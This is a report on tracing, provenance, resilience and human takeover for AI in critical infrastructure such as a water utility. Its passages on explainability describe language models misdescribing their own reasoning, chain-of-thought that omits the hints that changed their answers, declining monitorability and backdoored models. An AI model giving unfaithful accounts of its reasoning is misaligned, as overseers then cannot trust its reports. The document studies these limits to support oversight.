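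ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing for journalists, lists three large losses of generation in south-western Spain within about 20 seconds, of 355, 727 and 928 megawatts. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, an account of the panel's earlier factual report, gives the times of two of the disconnections, both near Badajoz, as 12:33:16.460 and 12:33:16.820, which is 0.36 seconds apart. If the two sites' clocks had differed by half a second, an investigator could have put the disconnections in the wrong order.

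Accurate clocks are not always enough to tell cause from effect. The recorded voltage at the first of these disconnections was 435.4 kilovolts, just above Spain's upper limit of 435. The disconnection itself might have caused part of that high reading, because the instruments calculate and time-stamp their readings in a way that could have included some of the effect of losing the generators. The reading alone therefore does not show that high voltage forced the generators off.

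The panel received data promptly from Portugal and France, but had significant difficulty obtaining good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies. Five months after the blackout, it did not know why most of the disconnections had happened. In its final report, quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026), the panel still could not identify why some generators had disconnected before the blackout, because fault recordings were missing. The owners all said they had no recordings to supply. The panel also warned that some data was not timed accurately enough to establish the exact sequence of events, and that its list of events might be incomplete.

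The panel could still explain the blackout as a whole. It found that oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections had combined to raise the voltage until generators disconnected in a cascade. It had better evidence about the grid than about particular machines, because separate organisations measured the grid independently, whereas a generator's fault recorder might be the only source for what happened inside the plant. Similarly, the supplier's records might be Aldermere's only source for what happened inside its agent. A right to see those records is of little use if the supplier never made them, so the utility should check every month that it can retrieve a complete trace of an ordinary schedule.

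The Iberian report left national authorities to allocate liability. They will presumably face the same gaps, and an owner without a recording may find it hard to show that its equipment behaved properly.

### Clocks, identities and tamper-evident logs

A clock error can mislead an investigator even at a slow plant. Suppose the clock on Aldermere's server is 20 minutes fast. The log then shows the model's 03:00 decision at 03:20 and its 02:45 decision at 03:05. An investigator looking for the dose in force at 03:10 would choose the earlier decision and rerun the model on the wrong readings. Aldermere's clocks need to agree within a few seconds, whereas those on grid recorders need to agree within a small fraction of a second. Equipment in both settings should set its clock automatically from a common source and record when it last did so.

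The trace also has to show whether a person or an AI agent took each action. If the agent logs in through a staff member's account to read maintenance orders, an approval from that account may have come from either of them. Each AI agent should therefore have its own account and credentials, with permission only for its own job, and its records should name the person or department it is working for. Aldermere's agent could then draft a target but not accept one. If something went wrong, the utility could also block the agent without blocking night shift staff.

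People with a reason to hide a mistake may have access to the log. One defence is a hash chain, which uses a function *H* that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The log stores a fingerprint with each entry, calculated from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. Aldermere could guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation every five minutes, so that any later change to an earlier entry would create a mismatch. A system like this at FirstEnergy would have shown, to within five minutes, when somebody wrote the entry about the lost alarms. It would not have shown whether the entry was true, because a hash chain protects a wrong reading from a dirty sensor as well as it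 protects a correct one.

Most of these records are small, so they are cheap to store. If each dosing decision takes 2 kilobytes, a year's decisions take 70 megabytes. If each of the agent's drafts takes a megabyte, including the prompt and the documents it retrieved, a year's drafts take about 1.5 gigabytes. Five years of both would take about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Electrical recordings need more storage. A recorder that samples 12 channels 10,000 times a second, at two bytes a sample, produces about 7.6 terabytes a year. Operators therefore usually keep these recordings only for the seconds around a disturbance, and may lose the evidence if the recorder fails to detect the disturbance or later overwrites the file. Aldermere could use a similar rule more safely by keeping its main records for five years and automatically protecting everything from the 24 hours before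 any relay action. The six months of logs that EU law will require for high-risk systems would not be long enough for the utility to compare one warm storm with the previous one.

The larger problems with tracing are the staff time it takes and the sensitive information it collects. Someone has to update the links between layers whenever a supplier changes its software. An intruder who obtained a complete archive of prompts would learn where the plant is weak. Staff may also dislike a system that records how long they looked at each schedule before accepting it.

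### Bills of materials, signatures and lineage

Even a complete trace of the agent's draft identifies the underlying model version only by name. To find out what that version contains, Aldermere needs provenance, a verifiable record of where data, a model or software came from and how it changed.

The usual tool for ordinary software is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components and the components inside them. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued with 17 partner agencies in July, replaces American guidance from 2021. The new version adds a fingerprint of each component and a digital signature from whoever wrote the list. The list's writer should also state the stage of building the software at which they made it, and mark what they do not know. The guidance creates no new requirements, though the agencies note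 that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

A software bill of materials needs further entries for an AI system because a model's behaviour comes from its weights and training. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of these entries in May, its first guidance on the subject. The list's seven clusters cover the document itself, the whole system, its models, its data sets, infrastructure, security and performance. For the whole system, the bill should describe how data move between components and to outside services. For each model, it should give the version, a fingerprint of a file such as the weights, known limitations, and the earlier model it was developed from.

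ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cyber security agency, emphasises faster responses to vulnerabilities and security breaches. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, Aldermere could use a bill of materials to check in minutes whether its agent's model is derived from it, instead of waiting for the supplier to reply. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026) passed the guidance on to the water sector two days after its publication.

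The utility can check a fingerprint itself if it has the model file. In model signing, the developer calculates a fingerprint of the weights and signs it with a secret key. The operator then verifies the signature before loading the model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Signing doesn't help much with the hosted agent, because Aldermere never receives the file and would need remote attestation to check which model the supplier's machine had loaded.

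Dataset lineage extends the history back to the training records. For the dosing model, Aldermere would keep the original sensor readings, every program that altered them, and a fingerprint of each version of the dataset. Suppose an engineer once deleted all readings above 30 units because they looked like sensor errors. Some came from real storms, so the model became worse in cloudy water. An investigator could use the lineage record to find the deletion and restore the readings, instead of mistaking the gap for five years of good weather. The record would also help reveal data poisoning.

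European standards for these practices are at different stages. In January 2026 the standards organisation ETSI announced EN 304 223, a baseline security standard for AI. It calls on developers to release fingerprints of the model components they share, and on operators to log system and user actions for investigations. ISO/IEC 24970, a more specialised standard on AI logging meant to support the EU AI Act, was still a draft in November 2025. Aldermere can therefore cite a published standard when it asks a supplier for fingerprints and logs, but it will have to write many of the details into the contract.

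A bill of materials can only partly support the traceable reasons that Sheh and Stanley propose for diagnostic assistants. For example, it can identify which model and which edition of a pump manual the assistant used. It cannot show why the assistant chose one repair over another, because it describes only the system's contents.

### A record of what happened and an explanation of why

The timeline of the 2003 blackout shows that an alarm program stopped and trees touched power lines. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a separate report by the grid-standards body, rejects such "inanimate events" as causes and attributes the blackout to the decisions, actions and failures to act of the people and organisations involved. The trees, for example, touched the lines because someone had failed to cut them back.

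Aldermere's trace leaves a similar question open. The records show that a staff member accepted a target of 0.4 against the rules, but not whether that person had forgotten the rule, was too busy, or had seen the agent draft so many good targets that checking seemed pointless. The utility has to ask the staff member. Whatever the answer, the utility should change the software to reject targets below 0.6, because a rule that depends on someone's memory will sometimes fail.

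People also want to know why a model produced its answer. Rerunning the dosing model with one input changed is often enough to show this, as it was with the dirty sensor. Engineers also use attribution methods, which divide credit for an output among the inputs. These methods can mislead when inputs usually change together. For example, the river's flow and cloudiness both rise in storms, but some methods test the model on combinations absent from its training data, such as a flood of clear water. The resulting scores partly reflect how the model handles conditions that could not occur in the river.

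A plausible explanation of a model's output may have little to do with how the model produced it. In 2018, a Google-led team tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture on which an image classifier supposedly relied. With some popular methods, the highlights hardly changed when the team replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers. With more recent methods, researchers examine a model's internal signals and alter them to test their findings. In 2025, Anthropic used one of these methods to trace calculations in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, but gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

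That work also included a case of a model incorrectly describing how it did arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of internal steps to estimate the approximate sum and another to find the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may leave out the real cause of the answer. Another Anthropic team tested this in 2025 by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Much stronger models have replaced both, but this does not seem to have solved the problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,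 2026), reported in December that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

Aldermere should therefore treat the agent's stated reasons as possible explanations to test. Suppose the agent justified its target of 0.4 by citing the cool, dry forecast, but its prompt also contained an old maintenance order, which it didn't mention, asking for a low residual while technicians calibrated an analyser. Engineers could run the agent 20 times with the order and 20 times without it. If it drafts 0.4 in 15 of the runs with the order and only one of the runs without it, the order was very probably the cause. The experiment requires the original prompt, the hidden instructions and access to the same version of the model, so the utility has to run it before the supplier withdraws that version.

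### Whether an operator needs explanations

Some people think critical infrastructure should not depend on decisions nobody can explain, and Sheh and Stanley include explainability in their requirements for the sector. One reason is hazard analysis, which Adelard says is very difficult when decision-making is opaque, because engineers struggle to predict how a model will fail if they do not know how it reaches its answers. A trace does not help with failures that have not happened yet. Adelard also expects that staff may have to diagnose an AI's faults as they emerge, which is hard to do if they do not understand any of its outputs.

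Others think that full records and tested limits are enough. DNV's Christian Agrell takes a similar view. A working relay protects Aldermere's customers from a bad dose whatever the model's reasons were. Defenders of this view can also argue that a wrong explanation may do harm. If Aldermere had believed the agent's explanation about the weather, it would have left the old maintenance order in the prompt.

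They can also argue that people are not held to such a high standard. FirstEnergy told the 2003 investigators that it had discovered the loss of its first line while responding to a phone call at 15:36. The investigators found no evidence in the control room's logs or call transcripts that it knew of the loss before the blackout. They could assess the company's explanation only because they had these records to compare it with.

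The comparison with people is imperfect. An investigator can ask a staff member further questions, and colleagues know roughly what mistakes a trained person makes when tired or rushed. A language model's mistakes are less familiar, and the next version may make different ones. Engineers also need some understanding of a model to know which limits to set.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as an explanation. It would be better to require that operators can test a proposed cause by changing it and seeing whether the output changes than to require a fluent account from the AI itself. Operators should not rely on such an account, and requiring one would mostly encourage suppliers to provide convincing text. Aldermere's dosing model can meet the testing requirement now if the utility keeps the inputs and every version. The agent can meet it roughly, and only while the supplier keeps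 the old version available.

A complete trace and limits enforced by software should usually be enough for an AI that only advises or that acts behind independent protection. The case for demanding more is strongest when an AI acts alone and no separate device can stop it from causing serious harm. In that situation, an operator that cannot find the cause of a failure has no good grounds for switching the AI back on.

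After the closure at 03:40, Aldermere could restart the dosing model the same night. Staff would clean the sensor, restore the target of 0.6, and check the model's next few doses against hand-tested samples. They would set the targets themselves until engineers had finished their experiments on the agent.

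## Whether service continues under stress

While engineers investigate the agent, Aldermere's staff can set the chlorine targets themselves. They chose when to switch the agent off, but it could also stop in the middle of a storm because a telephone exchange has flooded or a distant data centre has failed. Whether people still get safe water in that case depends on what else has failed and what the staff can do without AI.

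### How AI and infrastructure can bring each other down

Pendleton and colleagues compare the adoption of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. They want governments and companies to act now, because changing course could be prohibitively expensive once AI is built in. An operator persuaded by this argument should assume that its AI will fail, and check that the service can continue without it before relying on it. Kolasky, who also co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper, calls in *From Code to Concrete* for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on.

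Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand with a hosted model, and the data centre draws its power from the same grid. In a blackout, the data centre runs on batteries and then generators until the fuel is gone, and the communications link may fail sooner. Once either fails, the operator has to restart the grid without the forecasts, and may have to restore power to the data centre to get them back. A restart plan should therefore work without any AI.

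Data centres can also disturb the grid. In July 2024 a faulty power line in Virginia disturbed the local voltage, and many data centres switched to their own back-up supplies at almost the same time. NERC reported that grid operators had not anticipated the resulting loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that data-centre disruptions could set off cascading failures in other critical systems. However, Krejsa's *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future* notes that data centres' demand for power is driving unusually high investment in modernising the American grid. This investment could make the grid sturdier if companies design the new equipment to ride through faults.

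Many proposed remedies are national. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, calls for making operational resilience a central aim of American AI security policy. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* proposes that the President designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, which would bring formal ways to share warnings and set standards. Either might help Aldermere hear about a supplier's problem sooner, but the utility would still need its own way of running the pumps.

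### The arithmetic of a hosted agent

The supplier's promise of 99.5% availability covers only its model service. The agent also needs a network connection, say 99.9% available, and the cloud region that hosts the rest of its software, say 99.95%. All three have to work at the same time. If they fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

0.995 × 0.999 × 0.9995 = 0.9935

The agent is therefore available 99.35% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so Aldermere should expect about 57 hours of downtime a year instead of the 44 that the supplier's figure implies.

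The obvious improvement is to pay for a second model service and switch to it when the first one fails. If both are 99.5% available and their failures are independent, each is down for 0.005 of the time and both are down together for:

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours = 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes a year

But the two services may rent space in the same data centre or use the same security company. Suppose a tenth of each one's downtime comes from causes that stop both. Then 0.0005 of the time is lost to shared failures, and only the remaining 0.0045 is independent:

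(0.0005 + 0.0045 × 0.0045) × 8,760 hours = 4.6 hours a year

A small overlap makes the pair about 20 times worse than in the simple calculation. Nearly all of the 4.6 hours comes from the shared causes, so a third service with the same weakness would hardly help.

| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime a year |
|---|---|---|
| One model service, network and cloud region | 99.35% | 57 hours |
| Two independent model services, considered alone | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |
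| Two model services with a tenth of their failures shared, considered alone | 99.95% | 4.6 hours |
| The same pair with one network and one cloud region | 99.80% | 18 hours |

In the last arrangement, about 13 of the 18 hours come from the network and the region. Aldermere might therefore gain more from a second network connection than from a third model, provided the two cables do not share a trench.

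The length of each outage matters as much as the total. The agent drafts a 24-hour schedule every six hours, so the old schedule still has 18 hours to run when a new draft is due. Aldermere would never run out of schedule if the 57 hours came as 57 separate one-hour outages, but a single 57-hour outage would leave staff without a schedule from the agent for at least 33 hours. A contract that promises only an annual percentage allows either.

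### What AI services have achieved

Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) examined the interface that other companies' software uses to access Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic reported availability of around 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. The institute considers this substandard for services sold to large organisations.

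The interface became more reliable over the summer. The status page of Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for the 90 days to 10 June, and Anthropic published the later ones on 26 August:

| Service | 90 days to 10 June | 90 days to 26 August | Hours lost in the later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface for other software | 99.17% | 99.46% | 12 |
| Chat website | 98.82% | 99.36% | 14 |
| Government service | 99.92% | 100.0% | None |

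Even the August figure for the interface is just short of the 99.5% that Aldermere's supplier promises. If the agent used this interface, the supplier could keep its promise only by having a backup model ready. The government service did much better, so critical customers have some reason to ask for a separate service.

The monitoring company Pulsetic gets far lower figures by counting the share of time in which a provider's status page listed no open incident. In late November, its figures for the previous 90 days were 73% for ChatGPT and 80% for Claude. The 73% figure understates how much of the time ChatGPT was usable, since 92 of its 105 incidents were minor and an incident may affect only one model or some users. Typical incidents lasted one to two hours, but the longest lasted 93 hours for ChatGPT and 149 for Claude. An operator should plan for incidents like the longest ones, which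 an average largely hides.

A service can meet its annual availability commitment and still fail in the few hours when its customer most needs it. Aldermere has about ten 12-hour storms a year, or 120 hours in total. If 20 of the agent's 57 hours of downtime fell during those storms, its availability during storms would be only 83%, although its annual availability would still be 99.35%. Downtime is likely to cluster in this way because storms can cut power and cables, and because a fault that affects many customers makes them all seek help at once.

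### Amazon's long recovery

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud data centres in Northern Virginia started an outage that lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service.

To keep that software available, Amazon ran three independent copies of the program that applies address updates, but two of them interfered with each other. One copy was unusually slow and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another then deleted the old set during cleanup because it was out of date. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and engineers had to repair the record by hand because the automation could not.

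Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption continued for another 12. Amazon's management software had lost contact with many of its physical servers and tried to reconnect to all of them. With so many servers, attempts expired before they could finish, and each expired attempt added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established recovery procedure for this, and eventually limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines. Later, automatic health checks began removing working equipment from service, and engineers had to switch off the automatic failover that depended on them.

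ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected, and heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messenger Signal was severely disrupted for hours. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but customers had trouble starting new ones. Customers with a spare system already running were therefore much better placed than those that planned to start one in an emergency. Using a different region did not always protect customers either, because a defect prevented some users of Amazon's Redshift database in every region from logging in while the Virginia systems were down.

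Aldermere's pump schedule would have outlasted this outage by at least three and a half hours, but the staff could have lost their usual means of asking for help. Amazon's support centre had moved to another region as designed, but a faulty subsystem kept legitimate customers out for nearly three hours. Amazon had designed the support centre to bypass the subsystem only if requests to it failed, and the subsystem was instead returning invalid data.

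### A faulty file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare protects websites from attacks and carries much of their traffic. One of its machine-learning models scores each request by how likely it is to have come from a program rather than a person. Cloudflare sends a file listing the features the model uses to its whole network every few minutes, so that the model can keep up with attackers.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare filled a model's input file with duplicate entries. The traffic software had room for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use, but the new file exceeded that limit. According to Cloudflare (2025), the software crashed and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The model had not made a mistake, but the traffic software could not run without the model's input file.

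The outage was hard to diagnose because only part of the database had the new permissions. Every five minutes the system produced a new file that could be good or bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down too. About three hours after the first errors, they restored most core traffic by installing an earlier version of the file. A backlog of login attempts then overwhelmed the page customers use to control their settings.

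Customers on Cloudflare's older traffic software saw no errors, but the model gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked suspected bots would also have blocked many real people. This kind of failure can be more dangerous in a plant, because a monitor that checks only whether a model is responding would miss it.

The outage affected both OpenAI and Anthropic (ThousandEyes, 2025). An operator that used one company's model and kept the other's as a backup might have lost both, because the two companies shared a supplier with which the operator had no contract. Before paying for a second model service, Aldermere should ask both companies which cloud, network and security firms they depend on. If they refuse to say, the utility can at least check their records for outages that began at the same time.

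After the November outage, Cloudflare said that it would check its own configuration files as strictly as those from customers and add more ways to switch features off everywhere. Another outage on 5 December affected 28% of the applications it serves for about 25 minutes. The company then published a resilience plan, *Code Orange* (2025), subtitled "Fail Small". Operators can apply the same idea to models by installing an update at one plant first, although this slows urgent fixes.

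### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road.

Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco blackout. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm their choice, a precaution Waymo had introduced when it had fewer cars. The blackout caused a surge in these requests, and cars waited in traffic for answers. Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If 1,000 cars had sent requests at once and each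 answer had taken a minute, the last car would have waited about 14 minutes, even with all 70 workers helping San Francisco.

San Francisco's transportation authority counts more than 1,500 stalled Waymo cars during the December blackout (SFCTA, 2026). That figure may be too high. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and one car could stop several times. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

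Meanwhile, a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The surge that stalled the cars had also delayed the people who could move them, so the human fallback failed at the same time as the cars. Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* makes a related point about public institutions, whose AI can look well governed on paper while depending on staff and infrastructure that are the first to weaken under stress.

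Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the surge, although it does so by having the cars ask people less often. Since July 2026, California law has also required companies like Waymo to let emergency services reach a person within 30 seconds.

The improvements do not seem to have prepared the cars for every kind of emergency. On 4 July, with more than 100,000 people in San Francisco for the fireworks, Waymo's cars again contributed to gridlock. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety workers had not worked as designed. He has asked the state to require a working override and proof that the cars can cope with large incidents. Tests of this should combine several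 problems at once, because a car that can handle one junction where the lights are out may still have to wait if a thousand cars need help from the same person.

### Fallback modes, from mild to drastic

Writing about banks, Sandle (2026), in *When banking AI meets cloud failure*, argues that it is no longer enough to keep a model accurate, and that the bigger task is to keep AI under control when the infrastructure around it breaks. An operator can prepare by ranking its fallback modes and deciding in advance what will start each one. Aldermere's might look like this:

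| Fallback mode | Trigger | How the plant runs | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller local model | The hosted agent misses two drafts in a row | A model on the utility's own server drafts pump schedules for staff to accept | One day a week |
| Fixed rules | The dosing model sends nothing for 20 minutes, its inputs leave the tested range, or staff distrust it | A constant dose of 1.8 milligrams per litre, or 2.2 in bad weather; pumps follow reservoir level | One day a month |
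| Manual running | The controllers fail, or an intruder may have reached them | Staff set the pumps at local panels and test the water by hand | Twice a year for each member of staff |
| Controlled shutdown | Nobody can confirm that the residual is at least 0.3 milligrams per litre | The outlet stays closed and customers use water from the reservoirs | One hour a year, at night |

The smaller local model keeps some of the AI's benefits during an outage. It will probably write worse schedules than the hosted model, and it may repeat the hosted model's mistakes if it reads the same false maintenance order. Two missed drafts still leave 12 hours of the old schedule, so nobody has to hurry. Using the local model every week would show whether it still starts and can read the latest data. Aldermere could reasonably skip this mode, since fixed rules can run its pumps adequately. But a hospital that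 uses a language model to summarise patients' records has no fixed rule for the job.

Fixed rules need no data centre and very little computing. Aldermere's controller could start them with a watchdog, a timer that acts when an expected signal does not arrive. The dosing model is due to send a dose every 15 minutes, so the controller could switch after 20 minutes without one. It should not wait for staff to find the cause, because Cloudflare's engineers needed hours to find theirs. Requiring the model to work normally for six hours before staff reconnect it would stop the plant from switching back and forth as Cloudflare's network did.

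On a rehearsal day, a supervisor could disconnect the server without warning the shift. Twelve such days a year would use about 324 extra kilograms of chlorine, roughly 3% of the amount the model saves. If some fell during storms, they would also test the rule for bad weather.

Manual operation needs more people. If a hand test takes ten minutes and the staff need one every 15 minutes, testing alone occupies one person for 40 minutes of every hour. Two people could manage this for a shift but would struggle to keep it up for a week, especially if they also had to visit pumps around the site. Aldermere would need a list of trained people to call in, and a way to reach them when the telephones are down.

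The staff must also be able to start this mode without relying on the systems that have failed. Many of Cloudflare's customers could not log in to change their settings during the outage, because the login page depended on Cloudflare. If Aldermere's off switch requires a login through a cloud service, an internet failure could lock the staff out while the AI keeps running. A physical switch in the control room avoids this.

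Controlled shutdown works only while something else can meet the need. Aldermere's reservoirs hold 16 hours of water when they are full and demand is average. In a heatwave, demand might rise by half. If the reservoirs also started at 40 million litres because the agent had been saving electricity, the water would last seven hours. If the pipes emptied, firefighters would lose the water they need, and low pressure could draw in contaminated groundwater through leaks. The shutdown plan should therefore specify who gets the remaining water and when the utility would supply water with a warning to boil it rather than cut it off.

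A stopped machine may be unsafe for similar reasons. In the standard vocabulary for driverless cars, a "minimal risk condition" is the state a car should reach after a failure. Smith has argued for four years that the definition should set a minimum standard, and he thinks the San Francisco blackout showed why (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). A car can wait for hours at the kerb, but if it stops in a junction it may block an ambulance.

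An operator doesn't have to go through the modes in order. If an intruder might have changed the sensor readings, Aldermere should go straight to manual running, because both the local model and the fixed rules could receive false information. If the main power fails, the relay and its sensors should keep working on batteries, and the outlet valve should close by itself if those batteries fail too.

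The return to normal also needs rehearsing. Amazon had to slow its customers' requests while its systems caught up, and Cloudflare's login page failed again as people rushed back. Similarly, Aldermere could overload its electricity supply by restarting several large pumps at once to refill the reservoirs. Its plan could be to restart one pump every ten minutes and reconnect the dosing model only after the flow has settled.

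### Whether people can take over

Most of these plans rely on people at some point. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that is risky in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Someone who only watches a process gradually loses the skill of running it and lacks an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. Bainbridge observed that staff in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Staff who have to take over when an alarm sounds at night do not have that time.

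She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. At Aldermere, staff might need half an hour to understand what has happened, and by then badly treated water will have crossed the contact tank. The relay therefore has to protect customers at first, and staff must restore supply before the reservoirs run out.

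Recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In a study published in 2025, researchers examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. If lost skill caused the whole difference, a few months of using AI had made the doctors about a fifth less likely to find a growth without it.

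The study does not prove this, because it compared different patients at different times. In the later period, the detection rate with AI was about 25%, which was also below the earlier unaided rate. That suggests something else had changed too, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The result is still a good reason for operators to measure unaided performance before and after they introduce AI. To do this, Aldermere would need little more than a simulator and a few hours of each person's time.

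Experiments with air traffic controllers are closer to control-room work. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave experienced controllers an automated aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. While the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. But when it missed a conflict, controllers were worse at detecting that conflict than when they worked without the aid. The aid was far simpler than a modern AI system, but Aldermere's reviewers face a similar problem when the agent leaves something out of a schedule that otherwise looks good.

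Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the usual display and recognising failed instruments. A rehearsal in which Aldermere's staff only turn a dosing pump by hand would therefore miss the skills more likely to fade. The instructor should also give them a false cloudiness reading and see whether anyone notices that it doesn't fit the weather.

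People can also cause outages. McCoy (2026), in *Blaming AI for Outages Overlooks the People Who Restore Service*, cites a survey in which nearly 40% of organisations had suffered a major outage from human error within three years. In 85% of those incidents, staff had not followed the procedure or the procedure was wrong. An experienced worker may work around a flawed procedure for years without writing down the fix, which is then lost when that worker leaves. McCoy suggests that before a company automates a job, a colleague should watch the person who does it and then test the revised instructions on a past problem. At Aldermere, a newer employee could try to run the pumps for a day from the written plan alone, while the person who wrote it watched in silence.

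Some engineers reply that human takeover is already impossible for many tasks. When a power line short-circuits, protective equipment disconnects it in about a tenth of a second. In the Iberian blackout, three large losses of generation came within about 20 seconds, and no operator, however well trained, could have diagnosed the first before the third. Requiring a person to be ready to replace the AI in such tasks makes no sense, and a plan that relies on human takeover is dangerous.

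That reply is right about the first seconds, and it supports putting simple automatic protection behind a fast AI system, as engineers have long done with power lines. But operators still need skilled people to decide whether to reconnect a line, which customers to supply first and whether the AI's readings are correct. The 2003 blackout in North America developed over more than an hour, during which well-informed staff could have acted.

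Using AI may also leave people less time to take over. A grid operator with excellent forecasts may keep less spare generation, and Aldermere may keep less water in its reservoirs, because the AI usually makes the reserve unnecessary. An operator can guard against this by measuring how long a takeover takes and preventing the AI from reducing the reserve below what is needed for that time. If Aldermere's rehearsals show that calling in staff, starting manual operation and confirming that the water is safe takes eight hours, it needs at least 45 million litres in its reservoirs during a heatwave, so the present software limit of 40 million would be too low.

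## Who should check the evidence

If Aldermere says its staff can take over within eight hours, the figure comes from rehearsals that its own managers ran and timed. An outsider could check it by arriving one night, asking for a rehearsal and timing it. Auditability is an outsider's ability to test a claim in this way. The claim has to be precise enough to be proved wrong, and the outsider needs access to the evidence that could disprove it. "The agent is safe" is too vague to audit, but "The agent drafts an acceptable schedule on 98% of days" is auditable if Aldermere defines "acceptable" and the supplier lets someone else rerun the same version.

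The supplier, the operator, a paid outside auditor or a regulator could check the evidence. The supplier knows most about the agent but wants to sell it. Aldermere, as the operator, knows its own river and reservoirs, but the manager who chose the AI may not want to hear that the choice was a mistake. A paid auditor is skilled and somewhat independent, but may hope for more work from the same client. A regulator can compel answers and has nothing to sell, but it has many plants to oversee and may know less about AI than the companies it inspects.

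### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

If Aldermere were in the EU and its dosing model counted as high-risk, the utility would do its own check of the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of AI for infrastructure follow a procedure called internal control, which doesn't involve a notified body (an outside assessor approved by national authorities). The July 2026 amendment did not change this rule, since it rewrote only the paragraph on AI inside regulated products such as lifts. The European Union explained in the same text that, among the other listed uses, notified bodies currently assess only biometric systems.

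Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) reproduces the three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that its design process and later monitoring match that documentation. Aldermere would write the documents, approve them and rely on them. It would have to repeat the assessment after any substantial modification.

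In the original Act, legislators reasoned that outside assessment should stay limited, at least at first, because professional certifiers were experienced in product safety and the risks here were different in nature. The late assessment arrangements, which were one reason for the July delay, support that caution.

In 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities objected to self-assessment. They wanted an outside body to assess high-risk AI in general before it went into use. One problem with self-assessment is that people tend to repeat their own mistakes. An engineer who thought five years of river data were enough when building the model will probably think so again when checking it.

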